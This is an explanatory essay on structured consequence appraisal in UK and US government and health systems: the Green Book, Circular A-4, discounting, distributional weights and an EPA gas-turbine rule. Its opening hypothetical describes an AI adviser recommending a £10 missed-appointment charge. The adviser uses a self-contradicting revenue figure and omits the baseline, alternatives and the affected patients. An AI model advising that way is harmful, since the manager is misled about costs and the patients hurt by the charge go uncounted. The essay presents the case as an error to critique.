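# Structured consequence assessment for AI systems that advise governments and health systems

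## What advance appraisal is and where AI advice enters

Advance appraisal is a structured estimate of what each option would cause, made before an organisation chooses between them. Economists call it "ex ante" analysis. Governments use it for regulations, roads and spending programmes, and health services use it to choose which treatments to pay for. The best-known procedures are the US rules for analysing regulations, set out in the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4, and the appraisals of medicines by England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Officials, managers and clinicians now consult AI advisers on some of these decisions. An AI adviser is an AI system whose output informs a decision that one of these people makes.

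Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI adviser whether to charge patients £10 for every appointment they miss. Patients miss 10,000 a year. The adviser recommends the charge because it would raise £100,000 a year and make people turn up. But it would raise that much only if patients kept missing 10,000 appointments a year, which contradicts the claim that they would turn up. The adviser does not tell the manager how many appointments patients would miss without the charge, although the hospital has just started sending text reminders, or whether an easier way to cancel would work as well for less money. It also leaves out patients who miss appointments because they have dementia or cannot leave work, and those who would stop booking for fear of the fee.

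### The common steps

Most appraisal procedures share the same steps under different names. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which UK government departments must follow for significant public spending, sets them out fairly plainly. An official begins by defining the problem and the outcome wanted. This first step matters for the hospital because a charge that everyone pays without changing their behaviour would help with lost income but not with empty clinic slots.

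The next step is to set the baseline, which is what would happen without the proposed measure. HM Treasury calls it "business as usual" and warns that it does not mean doing nothing, since people and organisations go on adapting. If an official sets too pessimistic a baseline, almost any measure will look good. Suppose missed appointments would fall from 10,000 to 8,000 with reminders alone, and to 7,000 with the charge. The charge then accounts for a reduction of 1,000, not 3,000. The other 2,000 are "deadweight", outcomes that would have happened anyway.

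The official then lists options. HM Treasury suggests a shortlist of about five, which must include the baseline and should normally include a "do minimum", the option that does only enough to achieve the objective. The hospital might list the charge alongside a second reminder, online cancellation and deliberate overbooking.

Scope is the set of effects, people, places and years that an appraisal counts. UK appraisals cover all UK residents but leave out visitors and most people abroad. They usually count effects over ten years for a regulation and sixty for a new road or building. Much of the argument over any appraisal is about scope, because effects outside it are not counted, however large they are.

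Indirect effects are the hardest to place. They arise through people's or institutions' responses, or fall outside the measure's stated aim. For example, patients may stop booking appointments and turn up months later in the emergency department. HM Treasury tells officials to look for incentives to "game the system" and for displacement, where a gain in one place comes at the expense of another nearby. It also says they must not count the general boost that public spending gives to household incomes, because nearly any spending produces it, so it cannot help them choose between options. Officials can apply the same test to other indirect effects by asking whether counting them helps to distinguish the options.

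Once the scope is settled, the official estimates the effects. Cost-benefit analysis expresses costs and benefits in money and compares the totals. If each recovered appointment is worth £120, and collecting the charge costs £60,000 a year, then 1,000 recovered appointments bring £120,000 and the net gain is £60,000. This calculation excludes the £70,000 that patients would pay in charges because HM Treasury classes a fine as an economic transfer, a cost to one party and an equal benefit to another, which leaves society as a whole no richer. The AI adviser's headline figure was a transfer of this kind. Some effects, such as patients' trust in the hospital, are hard to price, so the official describes them in numbers or words. Officials must also correct for optimism bias, their documented tendency to estimate costs too low and benefits too high, by adjusting for the errors in past forecasts.

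Cost-effectiveness analysis compares extra cost with extra health or another outcome not measured in money. The usual unit of health is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health or its equivalent. York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* (2026) compares two lives. Ten years at 0.8 of full health come to 8 QALYs, while five years at full health followed by five at 0.3 come to 6.5.

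### Discounting

Effects that arrive later count for less. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, give the standard formula:

present value = (expected benefits in year t − expected costs in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the yearly discount rate. At 3%, a benefit of £100 ten years from now is worth £74.41 today.

The discount rate rests on judgements about society that can go out of date. Until this autumn the UK used 3.5% for the first thirty years. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) breaks that figure into 0.5% for impatience, 1% for the risk of catastrophe, and 2% because people will probably be richer later and will value an extra pound less. Freeman and Groom, whom the Treasury had commissioned, pointed out that the growth assumption behind the 2% reflected the years 1949 to 1999. They recommended a rate of 3%, and the Chancellor has adopted it, as the University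 of York (2026) announced in November. The change raises the present value of £100 received in thirty years from £35.63 to £41.20.

The reasoning behind discounting fits health badly, because people cannot save health as they save money, and an extra year of life does not lose its value as incomes rise. For the second reason, HM Treasury discounted effects on life and health at only 1.5% in its February 2026 guidance. Freeman and Groom would prefer to use one rate for everything and raise the money value of health over time.

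### Who gains, how sure, and what happens afterwards

Distributional analysis is the part of an appraisal that shows which groups gain and which lose, for instance how much of the £10 charge would fall on disabled patients. An official may also apply a distributional weight, a multiplier that makes a gain or loss count for more when it falls on a worse-off group. In the Green Book, the weight is the national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3, with incomes adjusted for household size. For patients on half the national median, the weight is about 2.46, so a £10 charge counts as a loss of roughly £24.60. If the hospital's matching gain has a weight of one, the transfer that cancelled out in the unweighted total becomes a net loss of £14.60 per charge. Officials must report the weighted and unweighted results side by side, which is sensible because the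 exponent is an estimate and the choice to weight at all is partly a moral one.

Sensitivity analysis means recalculating the result with different assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. Its most useful result is the switching value, the value of a key assumption at which the recommendation would change. With the figures above, the hospital's net gain disappears if the charge recovers only 500 appointments. It also disappears if the charge recovers all 1,000 but 300 patients a year put off care and each costs £200 more to treat later. A manager with those two numbers knows to find out, before deciding, how many appointments the charge is likely to recover and how many patients are likely to put off care.

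Officials still have to use judgement after these calculations are done. HM Treasury forbids them to reject a proposal just because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below some threshold, and accepts that a proposal with a ratio below one can still be good value if it has large benefits that have not been given a monetary value. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2026) records that it had to spell this out because officials kept relying on the ratio.

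The last two steps are publication and evaluation. Departments should publish the appraisal of a new law when they lay the law before Parliament. The UK government has also recently begun to publish the business cases for its major projects consistently, which, according to HM Treasury, it had never done before. Later, someone should check what happened, which in Britain is called evaluation. This check provides the forecast errors that the next appraisal needs. The effort at every step should match the stakes, so a £10 charge at one hospital needs only a page or two.

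### Two short histories

In the United States, presidents imposed appraisal on their own agencies. In 1981, Ronald Reagan issued Executive Order 12291, which directed agencies not to regulate unless the potential benefits to society "outweigh the potential costs to society". Each agency had to explain its reasoning in a regulatory impact analysis, a document appraising the proposed rule. The Cato Institute's *Harnessing Regulation* noted that same year that many costs and benefits are hard to quantify, and that Reagan had not explained how agencies should weigh them.

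In 1993, Bill Clinton's replacement, Executive Order 12866, softened the test by requiring that benefits "justify" costs, a word that the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* highlights. The order also required agencies to assess alternatives, "including the alternative of not regulating", as the Center for Progressive Reform quotes it. Clinton conceded that agencies could not quantify everything.

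Later presidents kept that order, with some departures. Stuart Shapiro, a former analyst in the White House office that reviews regulations, describes them in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*. In 2017 Donald Trump told agencies to remove two rules for each new one and to keep within a budget for regulatory costs. Neither instruction took account of benefits. Joe Biden repealed both in 2021. In October 2025 the same White House office cut its review of deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28 and listed some benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify. An appraisal informs a decision and may embarrass the person making it, but Shapiro observes that over the whole period, presidents almost always got their way when the analysis went against what they wanted.

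Health technology assessment, the appraisal of treatments, tests and devices, developed separately. In *Office of Technology Assessment health program*, Banta and Behney (2009) recount how the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment set up a health programme in 1975. Its staff found that doctors and officials lacked accessible information on whether treatments were safe and worked, although the methods for finding out were good enough. To remedy this, they promoted synthesising existing studies, and later reports addressed cost-effectiveness. Banta and Behney credit this work with shaping the field into the 1990s.

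Britain's National Health Service (NHS) began its own assessment programme in 1993, after a decision to spend up to 1.5% of its budget on research, according to *Nasty or nice?*, a history of the British experience. The programme produced good studies, but practice changed less than policymakers had hoped. That disappointment led to NICE's founding in 1999, as *Health technology assessment in the United Kingdom* explains. NICE says it was set up to create consistent guidelines and end the rationing of treatment by postcode. It first assessed zanamivir, a flu drug, and the next year assessed wisdom tooth extraction.

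### Appraising the system and appraising its advice

In both histories, people appraise a measure. AI advice adds a second thing to appraise, the adviser itself. This raises two separate questions. Should someone appraise the AI system before anyone uses it, and should its advice include an appraisal of the decision at hand?

Governments have done more to assess the AI systems themselves. Some require agencies to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a form or report on an automated system's risks, before using the system. A benefits office, for example, might complete one before letting software flag claims for checking. Medical regulators test AI products as they test other devices. The MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the UK's medicines regulator opened a new phase of its AI Airlock, a supervised testing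 scheme for medical AI, and ministers backed in full the recommendations of a commission on AI in the NHS.

A system can pass such a check and still give the bad answer about the £10 charge, because appraising the system and appraising the charge involve different baselines. The first compares the hospital with and without the AI adviser, counting staff time, errors and complaints. The second compares missed appointments with and without the charge. A high average score on test questions is evidence about the system's general reliability, but it is not an estimate of how many patients would stop booking at this hospital. The gap is wider for a general-purpose model, because the people who approve it cannot list the questions users will ask. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) also notes that identical algorithms can lead to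 different results in different organisations.

An untested system can also produce a document with a baseline, five options and a table of switching values, but every figure in the document may be wrong.

British practice already separates assessing human advisers from appraising their advice. Everyone who develops, reviews or approves a UK government spending proposal must receive training and accreditation, but HM Treasury still expects the advice on each proposal to set out its own appraisal, including a baseline. The comparison is weaker for a tool that performs one narrow task thousands of times. Such a tool is closer to a laboratory test than to an economist, and a thorough trial of it may cover nearly everything that matters about its individual outputs.

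### One patient, a queue, or a rule for everyone

How far the analogy holds depends on what the advice influences. Some AI advisers, such as software that marks possible fractures on X-rays for a doctor to check, influence the care of one patient at a time. Because each output affects only one patient and the task repeats, a health service can appraise the whole class of outputs once, by comparing patients' outcomes with and without the tool, instead of preparing a cost-benefit table for every X-ray.

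Other systems rank cases, such as patients for extra care or benefit claims for inspection. When places are limited, moving one person up the ranking moves someone else down. Average accuracy can be high even when the errors fall mostly on one group, so the appraisal centres on distributional analysis.

An AI adviser may also influence a rule that binds everyone, such as the hospital charge or a draft regulation. Such a decision is made once, so nobody can average over thousands of similar outputs, and much of the result depends on how people respond. The case for including an appraisal in the advice is strongest for these decisions, which prior testing of the system covers least.

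Researchers more often sort these systems in other ways, such as by whether the AI suggests, offloads or supersedes a human judgement. Rystrøm and colleagues object that a "suggesting" system might produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of text, which raise quite different problems. They sort by technology instead, from hand-coded rules to agents. Their objection also applies to sorting by reach. A points system that any official can read and an opaque statistical model may order the same queue, but a claimant can contest the points system far more easily. Reach helps identify which effects an appraisal should cover, while the technology largely determines how well an outsider can check the reasoning.

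The categories also overlap. Someone has to choose how suspicious a shadow on an X-ray must look before the fracture software marks it. Once every hospital uses the same setting, that choice acts as a rule for all patients, even though each doctor sees only advice about one patient.

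## How US agencies appraise a rule: Circular A-4

When a US federal agency plans a regulation with large effects, it writes a regulatory impact analysis and sends it, with the draft rule, to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations. OIRA is part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), whose Circular A-4 gives agencies unusually detailed instructions for writing the analysis.

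The circular exists in two versions. OMB issued the first in September 2003. John Graham, then head of OIRA, told senior officials that it would apply from January 2004 to proposed rules with a yearly effect on the economy of $100 million or more (*OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*). It guided agencies for twenty years, until an order from Joe Biden led OMB to draft a replacement (Hay and Xie 2023, *Circular A-4*). OMB finished the new text in November 2023. This second version was short-lived, and it covered proposed rules from March 2024 and most final rules only from January 2025 (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*).

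In January 2025 a White House order required OMB to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version, which OMB did in February. That April OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), likewise replaced the companion circular on federal programmes with its 1992 text in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. Agencies were still using the 2003 version of A-4 in February 2026, when Cordes (2026) discussed the reversal in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. Cordes, an economist at George Washington University who had reviewed the 2023 draft at OMB's invitation, thinks the old text is still useful but would have liked parts of the revision to survive.

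Most of the method is the same in both versions. They differ on these points:

| | 2003 text (reinstated in 2025) | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Agencies count important "ancillary benefits" and "countervailing risks" | Agencies count the same effects as "additional benefits and costs" |
| Effects abroad | Agencies report them separately | Agencies may include them in the main total in some cases |
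| Discount rate | 7% and 3% | 2% for thirty years, then lower |
| Distribution | Agencies describe who gains and who loses | Agencies may also weight gains and losses by income |
| Uncertainty, for rules with effects of $1 billion a year or more | Agencies must estimate probabilities formally | Agencies do so "when feasible and appropriate" |

### The need, the baseline and the options

OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) gives a hypothetical example of an air pollution rule that costs $200 million a year. The rule prevents deaths, a benefit worth $190 million a year. It also spares some people days of illness, a benefit nobody has yet managed to value.

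The agency must first explain why the problem needs a rule. Here the reason is a standard market failure, since a factory does not pay for the illness its smoke causes. Under the 2023 text, agencies could also cite biases in people's decisions, such as a buyer's habit of ignoring a car's fuel costs. Cordes accepted this as a possible reason but warned that regulators have biases too. He wanted agencies to state which benefits depend on correcting people's mistakes, so that a sceptical reader could exclude them. The agency should also show why the federal government, rather than a state, should act.

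The agency next sets the baseline, which is harder when the law behind the rule is new. If Congress passes a law requiring cleaner air and the agency writes the first rule under it, the rule might appear to have no costs or benefits when compared with a world where the law already applies. OMB therefore generally wants the agency to compare the rule with a world without the law, unless the agency had essentially no discretion over what to write.

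Repeals need an appraisal too. Under the 2023 text, an agency that delays or reverses a recent rule should compare its plan with a world in which that rule takes effect as first issued. The health benefits the public gives up then count as a cost of the repeal. Money that firms have already spent on filters and cannot recover does not count as a saving. OMB also warns that an agency has probably used two different baselines by mistake if it promises large effects in a rule's preamble but finds tiny ones in its analysis.

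The agency then compares options, usually from mild to strict. Suppose a mild version of the pollution rule costs $50 million and brings benefits of $100 million, while a strict version costs $200 million and brings $280 million. The mild version has the better ratio of benefits to costs, 2 against 1.4. But the strict version leaves society $80 million better off and the mild one only $50 million, so OMB would favour the strict one and tells agencies not to choose by the ratio. (Ratios matter more to a health service with a fixed budget, where the extra $150 million would have to come from other patients.)

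### Putting a value on benefits and side effects

OMB wants agencies to value benefits by what people would pay for them. For deaths, that means what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. If a rule lowers the yearly risk of death by one in 100,000 for 1.9 million people, it prevents 19 deaths a year on average. In 2022, agencies typically valued each prevented death at $10 million to $12 million, a figure economists call the value of a statistical life. At $10 million each, the 19 deaths come to the $190 million in the example. The figure reflects what many people would pay for small reductions in risk, and OMB warns against applying it to any identifiable person.

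Agencies seldom have time to run their own studies, so they use values from existing ones. But OMB gives the example of a study of what visitors would pay for clearer views at the Grand Canyon, which agencies cannot use to value clearer air in a city.

Side effects can decide whether a rule looks worthwhile. Stricter fuel-economy standards for light trucks also cut pollution from oil refineries, because drivers buy less fuel. OMB advises agencies to list such effects, then focus on those large enough to change the ranking of the options. Agencies must support side effects with the same quality of evidence as intended effects. An agency that credits a labelling rule with preventing accidents must also include the cost of the precautions people take after reading the label.

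In the 2023 revision, OMB dropped the word "ancillary" for indirect effects, reasoning that the distinction between direct and indirect effects does not matter to the analysis. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a think tank that campaigns against regulation, objected that OMB was presenting a substantive change as a change of wording. Its worry is understandable when an agency justifies a rule mainly by reductions in a pollutant the rule does not target. But the 2003 version already required agencies to count important side effects and hold them to the same standard of evidence, so the new label probably affected the calculations less than how an agency could defend the result.

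An agency has to decide how far to follow a rule's consequences into other markets. OMB says this depends more on how closely the markets are connected than on how large they are. Suppose a rule makes one crop more expensive to grow and farmers switch to another. If the price of the second crop stays the same, the agency doesn't need to look further. If that price rises and shoppers change what they buy, the agency may need a model of the wider economy. OMB also says that when a bigger model would barely change the answer, the agency should improve its simple model instead.

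### Effects abroad

Under the 2003 text, agencies are to focus on US citizens and residents and report effects on other people separately. The 2023 text kept that focus for most rules but listed circumstances in which foreigners' gains and losses could enter the main total. The most important was a cross-border problem, such as greenhouse gas emissions, where counting worldwide effects might persuade other countries to act too. OMB had concluded in 2021 that nobody could separate the domestic harm of greenhouse gases from the global harm with reasonable accuracy.

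An agency that counted benefits to foreigners generally had to count costs to them as well. Even a purely domestic total had to include effects that reached Americans through foreign firms, such as higher prices when a rule raised an overseas manufacturer's costs.

Cordes suggests starting instead with how much Americans would pay for environmental benefits in other countries. Research suggests that they would pay something, but perhaps less than a dollar for each dollar of benefit abroad. He would list global effects alongside domestic ones, with the full global value as an upper bound. That seems a workable compromise, although what Americans would pay to benefit people abroad is much harder to observe than what they pay for their own safety.

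### Discount rates

Under the 2003 text, agencies calculate results using both a 7% discount rate, which approximates the pre-tax return on private investment, and a 3% rate, which approximates what savers earn on government bonds after inflation. OMB later arrived at its single rate of 2% by repeating the savers' calculation with newer data. The average return over thirty years had fallen to 1.7%, and OMB added 0.3 percentage points to match a different measure of inflation.

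| Discount rate | Value today of $100 in thirty years |
|---|---|
| 7% | $13.14 |
| 3% | $41.20 |
| 2% | $55.21 |

A rule that protects people decades from now can therefore have net costs at a 7% discount rate but large net benefits at 2%. The rate matters much less when effects are short-lived. In OMB's example, a rule costs $100 million in its first year and brings benefits of $50 million a year for five years. Its net benefits are about $138 million at 2%, and would still be about $112 million at 7%.

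The 7% rate was meant to account for rules that reduce private investment. The 2023 version dropped it and instead had agencies multiply any cost or benefit that falls on investment by between 1.0 and 1.2 before discounting. In the five-year example, net benefits drop to $118 million if all the costs fall on investment and rise to about $185 million if all the benefits do.

The 2023 rate declines beyond thirty years because the right rate is uncertain, and the further ahead the agency looks, the more the lower possible rates dominate the average present value. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A benefit of $100 in a hundred years is worth $36.97 today at 1% and $0.76 at 5%. The average is $18.87, which is what a constant rate of about 1.7% would give, well below the 3% midpoint.

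Cordes agreed that 7% was too high as a default but thought the revised rate was too low, because central banks had held interest rates down for much of the period that OMB averaged. He proposed 3%, with 2% as the lower alternative and 4% or 5% as the upper.

### Effects that nobody can price

Some effects are hard to price because the research does not exist or would cost too much. Others, such as dignity and civil rights, have a value that is not fully captured by what individuals would pay. The agency should still describe these effects, and the 2023 text adds that it should summarize them in a prominently placed table, with its reasons for considering some more important than others.

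An agency can also calculate how large the missing effect would have to be. This is break-even analysis, and it uses the same arithmetic as a switching value, applied to an effect for which the agency has no estimate. In the pollution example, the costs exceed the priced benefits by $10 million. Without the rule, 100,000 people each lose two days a year to illness, or 200,000 days in all. The rule breaks even when:

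share of sick days prevented × value of a day × 200,000 = $10 million

| Share of sick days prevented | Value per day needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 10% | $500 |
| 25% | $200 |
| 50% | $100 |
| 75% | $67 |
| 100% | $50 |

Readers can now argue about specific numbers. Almost anyone would agree that avoiding a day of illness is worth more than $50, since eight hours at the federal minimum wage pay $58. But the $50 figure assumes that the rule prevents every sick day, which no rule is likely to do. If a day is worth $200, the rule must prevent a quarter of them, and an air-quality expert may well have a view on whether it would.

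Break-even analysis also works for disasters. A rule that costs $200 million a year to guard against an event that would cost $20 billion breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of the event by one percentage point. This calculation doesn't show whether the rule will achieve that reduction, and OMB warns agencies not to present a break-even figure as though it settled whether benefits exceed costs. An agency could easily choose a threshold that sounds modest and let readers assume the rule will reach it. Agencies may also stop putting a dollar value on an effect they used to price, as the Environmental Protection Agency did with health benefits in its 2026 rule on gas turbines.

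The technique is attractive for an AI adviser because the adviser does not have to invent an estimate of, say, how many patients a charge for missed appointments would deter.

### Uncertainty

OMB wants uncertain effects included in the total because leaving one out amounts to estimating it at zero, which is often a worse guess than a rough figure. The circular offers three levels of effort. An agency can discuss the main uncertainties in words, run a sensitivity analysis, or run a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation assigns a probability distribution to each uncertain input, then draws values from those distributions thousands of times and recalculates the result each time. For the pollution rule, it might show a 60% chance that benefits exceed costs, where a single estimate would show only a small gain or loss.

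When data are limited, the agency can use a structured survey to ask experts for probabilities. It should not rely on worst cases alone, because they don't show the reader what is likely.

The restored 2003 text requires a formal probability analysis for rules with yearly effects of $1 billion or more. The version it replaced was less strict, requiring the analysis only "when feasible and appropriate". That qualification was reasonable, since some of the largest rules rest on the weakest data, but it also gave agencies in a hurry an easy excuse to skip the analysis.

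The 2023 circular covers risk itself in more detail. People dislike risk, which is why they pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. A rule that prevents fires may therefore be worth more than the average loss it prevents. For the same reason, a rule that helps most when times are bad, such as one on pandemic preparedness, should be valued more highly.

### Review by OIRA, and by the courts

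Once the analysis is finished, OIRA's staff read it, circulate the draft rule to other departments and ask for changes. Graham and Noe (2026) explain in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* that an agency devoted to one mission can develop tunnel vision, while OIRA's career staff see analyses from across the government and stay when presidents leave. The office also settles disputes between departments. Graham and Noe both worked at OIRA from 2001 to 2006 and admit that this may bias their view.

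In February 2025 Donald Trump required independent agencies, which had largely escaped OIRA review, to submit their rules. Review of deregulation, however, has become lighter. An October 2025 memo cut its length to 28 days. The National Law Review reports that, under the memo, officials also presume deregulatory actions exempt from certain duties under other orders, including consultation with tribes.

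Courts provide a second check. Circular A-4 is guidance and cannot override a statute, but judges increasingly expect agencies to weigh costs against benefits unless Congress forbade it. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court found that the Environmental Protection Agency had acted unlawfully by refusing to consider whether the costs of regulating outweighed the benefits. Graham and Noe expect more such rulings since the court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. They cite a Texas court that this year struck down a rule on merger notifications, partly because the Federal Trade Commission had not adequately shown that the rule's benefits bore a reasonable relationship to its costs.

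At least two groups that did not write a regulatory impact analysis review it critically, and one of them can cancel the rule. A manager who asks an AI adviser a question usually has no such reviewers to check the answer.

### Weighting gains and losses by income

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts a dollar as a dollar, whoever gains or loses it. The 2003 text asks agencies to describe separately how a rule affects different groups. The 2023 text went further and allowed distributional weights:

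weight = (group's median income ÷ US median income)^−1.4

The exponent is OMB's estimate of how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If income goes up by 1%, an extra dollar is worth about 1.4% less to the person receiving it. HM Treasury uses almost the same formula with an exponent of 1.3.

A rule might cost people with twice the median income $100 and give people with half the median income $60. Without weights, its net cost is $40. The richer group's weight is 2^−1.4, or about 0.38, and the poorer group's is 0.5^−1.4, or about 2.64. With these weights, the cost is about $38 and the benefit is about $158, for a net benefit of about $120.

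The rule produces a weighted net gain at any exponent above about 0.37, though the size of the gain is much less certain than its sign. With an exponent of 1, the weights are 0.5 and 2 and the gain is $70. The rule fails on weighted grounds only if extra income loses its value very slowly as income rises.

OMB made one exception, which is that agencies should not weight the value of preventing a death by income, because they already use the same figure for everyone. If they valued lives by what each group would actually pay, richer people's lives would count for more. Using a single figure removes that difference, so adding a weight would correct for income twice. The two corrections match exactly only if willingness to pay for safety rises with income at the same rate as the value of an extra dollar falls, which OMB assumes.

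### The dispute over weights

The argument for weighting starts from the idea that an extra dollar improves a poor person's wellbeing more than a rich person's. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) presents weighting as a way to count everyone's welfare equally, so that a dollar recorded in the analysis represents the same amount of welfare for a cleaner as for a surgeon. OMB adds that every total uses weights, and the traditional method sets them all to one.

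*Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs*, a 2023 article, separates two reasons for using weights. It recommends weights to account for extra income being worth less to the rich, but not to reflect a wish to see welfare itself shared more equally. This distinction helps answer the complaint that weighting brings political judgments into the calculation, since the first reason is at least partly a factual claim about how much good money does.

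Cordes doubts that the factual case for weighting is strong enough. He thinks the idea that extra income matters less as people grow richer rests more on what seems reasonable than on evidence. Even if it holds for one person over time, it may not hold between two people. He also objects to combining the question of whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs with the question of whether its effects are fair, because a single weighted total hides the answer to both. He would rather do what US officials do when they analyse taxes, which is to show who gains and who loses, leave the figures unweighted, and let elected politicians decide how much the difference matters.

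The two sides differ less on presentation than they seem to. An agency that used weights still had to publish the traditional total, and it could not treat the weighted figure as its main estimate if that figure was less informative. Cordes said that if agencies must weight, they should show the unweighted result first. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which number to put first, which matters when busy officials read only one.

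The more serious difficulty is working out who ultimately pays. Cordes gives the example of a rule that makes producers cut carbon emissions. The producers pay first, but they may then lower wages or raise prices. In the earlier example of a rule that costs the richer group $100, if half of that cost reaches the poorer group through higher prices, the unweighted loss is still $40, but the weighted gain falls from about $120 to about $7. An agency that slightly misjudges how much of the cost is passed on could report a weighted gain for a rule that makes poor people worse off.

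The separate table that Cordes prefers has the same problem as weights, because the agency must still know where the costs end up. He says that agencies will need new skills to produce it. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) proposes that agencies start by working with the National Science Foundation to produce model analyses for different types of regulation, which others could copy. These would be useful whether or not agencies use weights.

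Many economists object to weighting for a different reason: the government can instead help poorer people by taxing richer people and transferring the money. The rule in the example gives the poorer group $60 for every $100 it takes from the richer one. A tax and cash payment that together lost less than $40 of each $100 would help the poorer group more at the same cost to the richer one. On this view, regulators should seek the largest unweighted gain and leave redistribution to the tax system.

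The reply is that an agency writing a pollution rule cannot raise taxes or send out cheques. If it rejects the rule, Congress does not have to give the poorer group its $60 another way, and often will not. The objection is convincing only when a better transfer is actually available, because otherwise the agency is comparing the rule with an alternative that does not exist.

Experience with the 2023 text could have settled some of this, but most final rules were subject to it for only about a month.

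### Rules that mainly move money

Weights would matter most for rules whose main purpose is to transfer money, the rules that a standard analysis handles worst. In 2019 the Trump administration proposed to restrict who could receive food aid. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2023) points out that the analysis recorded billions of dollars in lost food aid only as a "transfer" from recipients to the government. This was correct by the usual accounting rules, because the recipients' loss was the government's saving, but a reader who looked only at the costs and benefits would not have seen how much recipients stood to lose.

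The 2023 Circular let agencies enter the two sides of a transfer as a cost and a benefit, which makes the loss visible, but weighting the two sides is harder. A cut in food aid falls on poor households, whose losses get a high weight. The government's saving should get a low weight if it pays for a tax cut for the rich and a high weight if it pays for another programme for the poor. The agency usually cannot know how the money will be used, and OMB conceded that the right weight will often be indeterminate. A weighted total is therefore least reliable for the rules where distribution matters most.

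One option is to exempt tax and transfer rules from cost-benefit analysis. The argument for this is that the unweighted total starts near zero by construction, so it offers little help in choosing between a generous rule and a harsh one, and that Congress has usually decided the main question already. However, transfers change what people do. OMB gives the example of a 5% increase in a benefit available only to retired people, which might lead some workers to retire sooner. A table of payments would not show the resulting effects across the labour market. An agency could be excused from producing a net total but still be required to estimate those responses, how many households lose money, and how much each loses.

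## An air pollution rule whose health benefits were given no dollar value

For decades, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put a dollar value on cleaner air. It stopped in January 2026, in a rule that limits pollution from new gas turbines. The turbines burn natural gas to generate electricity or drive pipeline compressors, and they emit nitrogen oxides, which react in the air to form ozone and fine particles. Both harm the lungs, and fine particles also cause heart disease and early deaths.

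EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024), published under Joe Biden, put the yearly health benefits of the proposed rule at $27 million by one estimate and $92 million by another. EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), published with the final rule under Donald Trump, gave the costs in dollars but put no dollar value on changes in fine particles or ozone.

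### Two different rules

The final rule was much weaker than the proposal, so neither $27 million nor $92 million can simply be used as the missing figure. In 2024 EPA proposed that most new turbines meet limits based on selective catalytic reduction, which mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Under the final rule, only large turbines that run at more than 45% of capacity must meet such a limit, and companies were already fitting the equipment to nearly all of them. EPA also relaxed the limit for large, efficient turbines that run less often, because some of the newest models can't meet the old limit without a catalyst.

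| | 2024 proposal | 2026 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| New turbines a year | 47 | 44 |
| New turbines a year with higher costs | 22 | 3 |
| Cut in nitrogen oxides in 2032 | 2,659 tons | 15 to 296 tons |
| Effect on turbine owners, per year | Cost of $22.6 million | Saving of $4.8 million to $12.4 million |
| Health benefits of less nitrogen oxide, per year | $27 million and $92 million | No dollar value |
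| Harm from side effects, per year | $12 million and $23 million | No dollar value |
| Discount rate for these figures | 2% | 3% |

The catalysts cause most of the side effects. Some ammonia escapes and forms fine particles, and the equipment makes turbines burn slightly more fuel. After subtracting costs and side effects, EPA produced two separate estimates in 2024, a net loss of $8 million a year and a net gain of $46 million a year. It warned readers not to treat them as lower and upper bounds.

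The 2026 saving needs a closer look. The stricter limits cost owners $2.8 million a year, but the relaxed limit lets some of them buy efficient turbines that save $7.6 million to $15.2 million, mainly in fuel. EPA counted those fuel savings over each turbine's thirty-year life, while it counted the running costs of the stricter limits only until 2032. It acknowledged leaving out the later running costs. If they continued for thirty years too, they would add roughly $45 million to the present value of the costs. The low end of EPA's result would then change from a total saving of $34 million to a cost of about $11 million. (EPA also thinks it overestimated the cost of controls on smaller turbines, which would offset some of this.)

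### From a ton of pollution to a dollar figure

In 2024, EPA calculated the health benefits for each year like this:

benefit = tons of nitrogen oxides avoided × health benefit per ton

For 2032, the lower estimate for fine particles is $53 million, from 2,659 tons at about $19,750 each. Ozone adds $15 million, for a total of $67 million after rounding. The higher estimate of the total is $230 million. The ozone figure matches EPA's value per ton only if the agency applied that value to about half the year's tons, presumably those emitted in the warmer months, when ozone forms.

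This calculation is uncertain at four points, starting with the emissions. EPA assumed that companies would keep building turbines at the rate of the previous five years. By 2026, it was warning that demand from data centres could make such projections too low. It also couldn't know where companies would build the turbines.

More people breathe the pollution from a ton released upwind of a city than from a ton released in open country. EPA would ideally have simulated how the pollution spreads, but it had no time, so it used a national average value per ton from industrial boilers, whose chimneys are of similar height. Using the value for power plants instead would have lowered the smaller benefit estimate by 23% and raised the larger one by 11%. The consultancy Industrial Economics had tested the per-ton method for EPA in 2019. For fine particles overall, the results were within 30% of a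 full simulation in four scenarios and within 60% in a fifth. For the particles that nitrogen oxides form, they were only within a factor of two.

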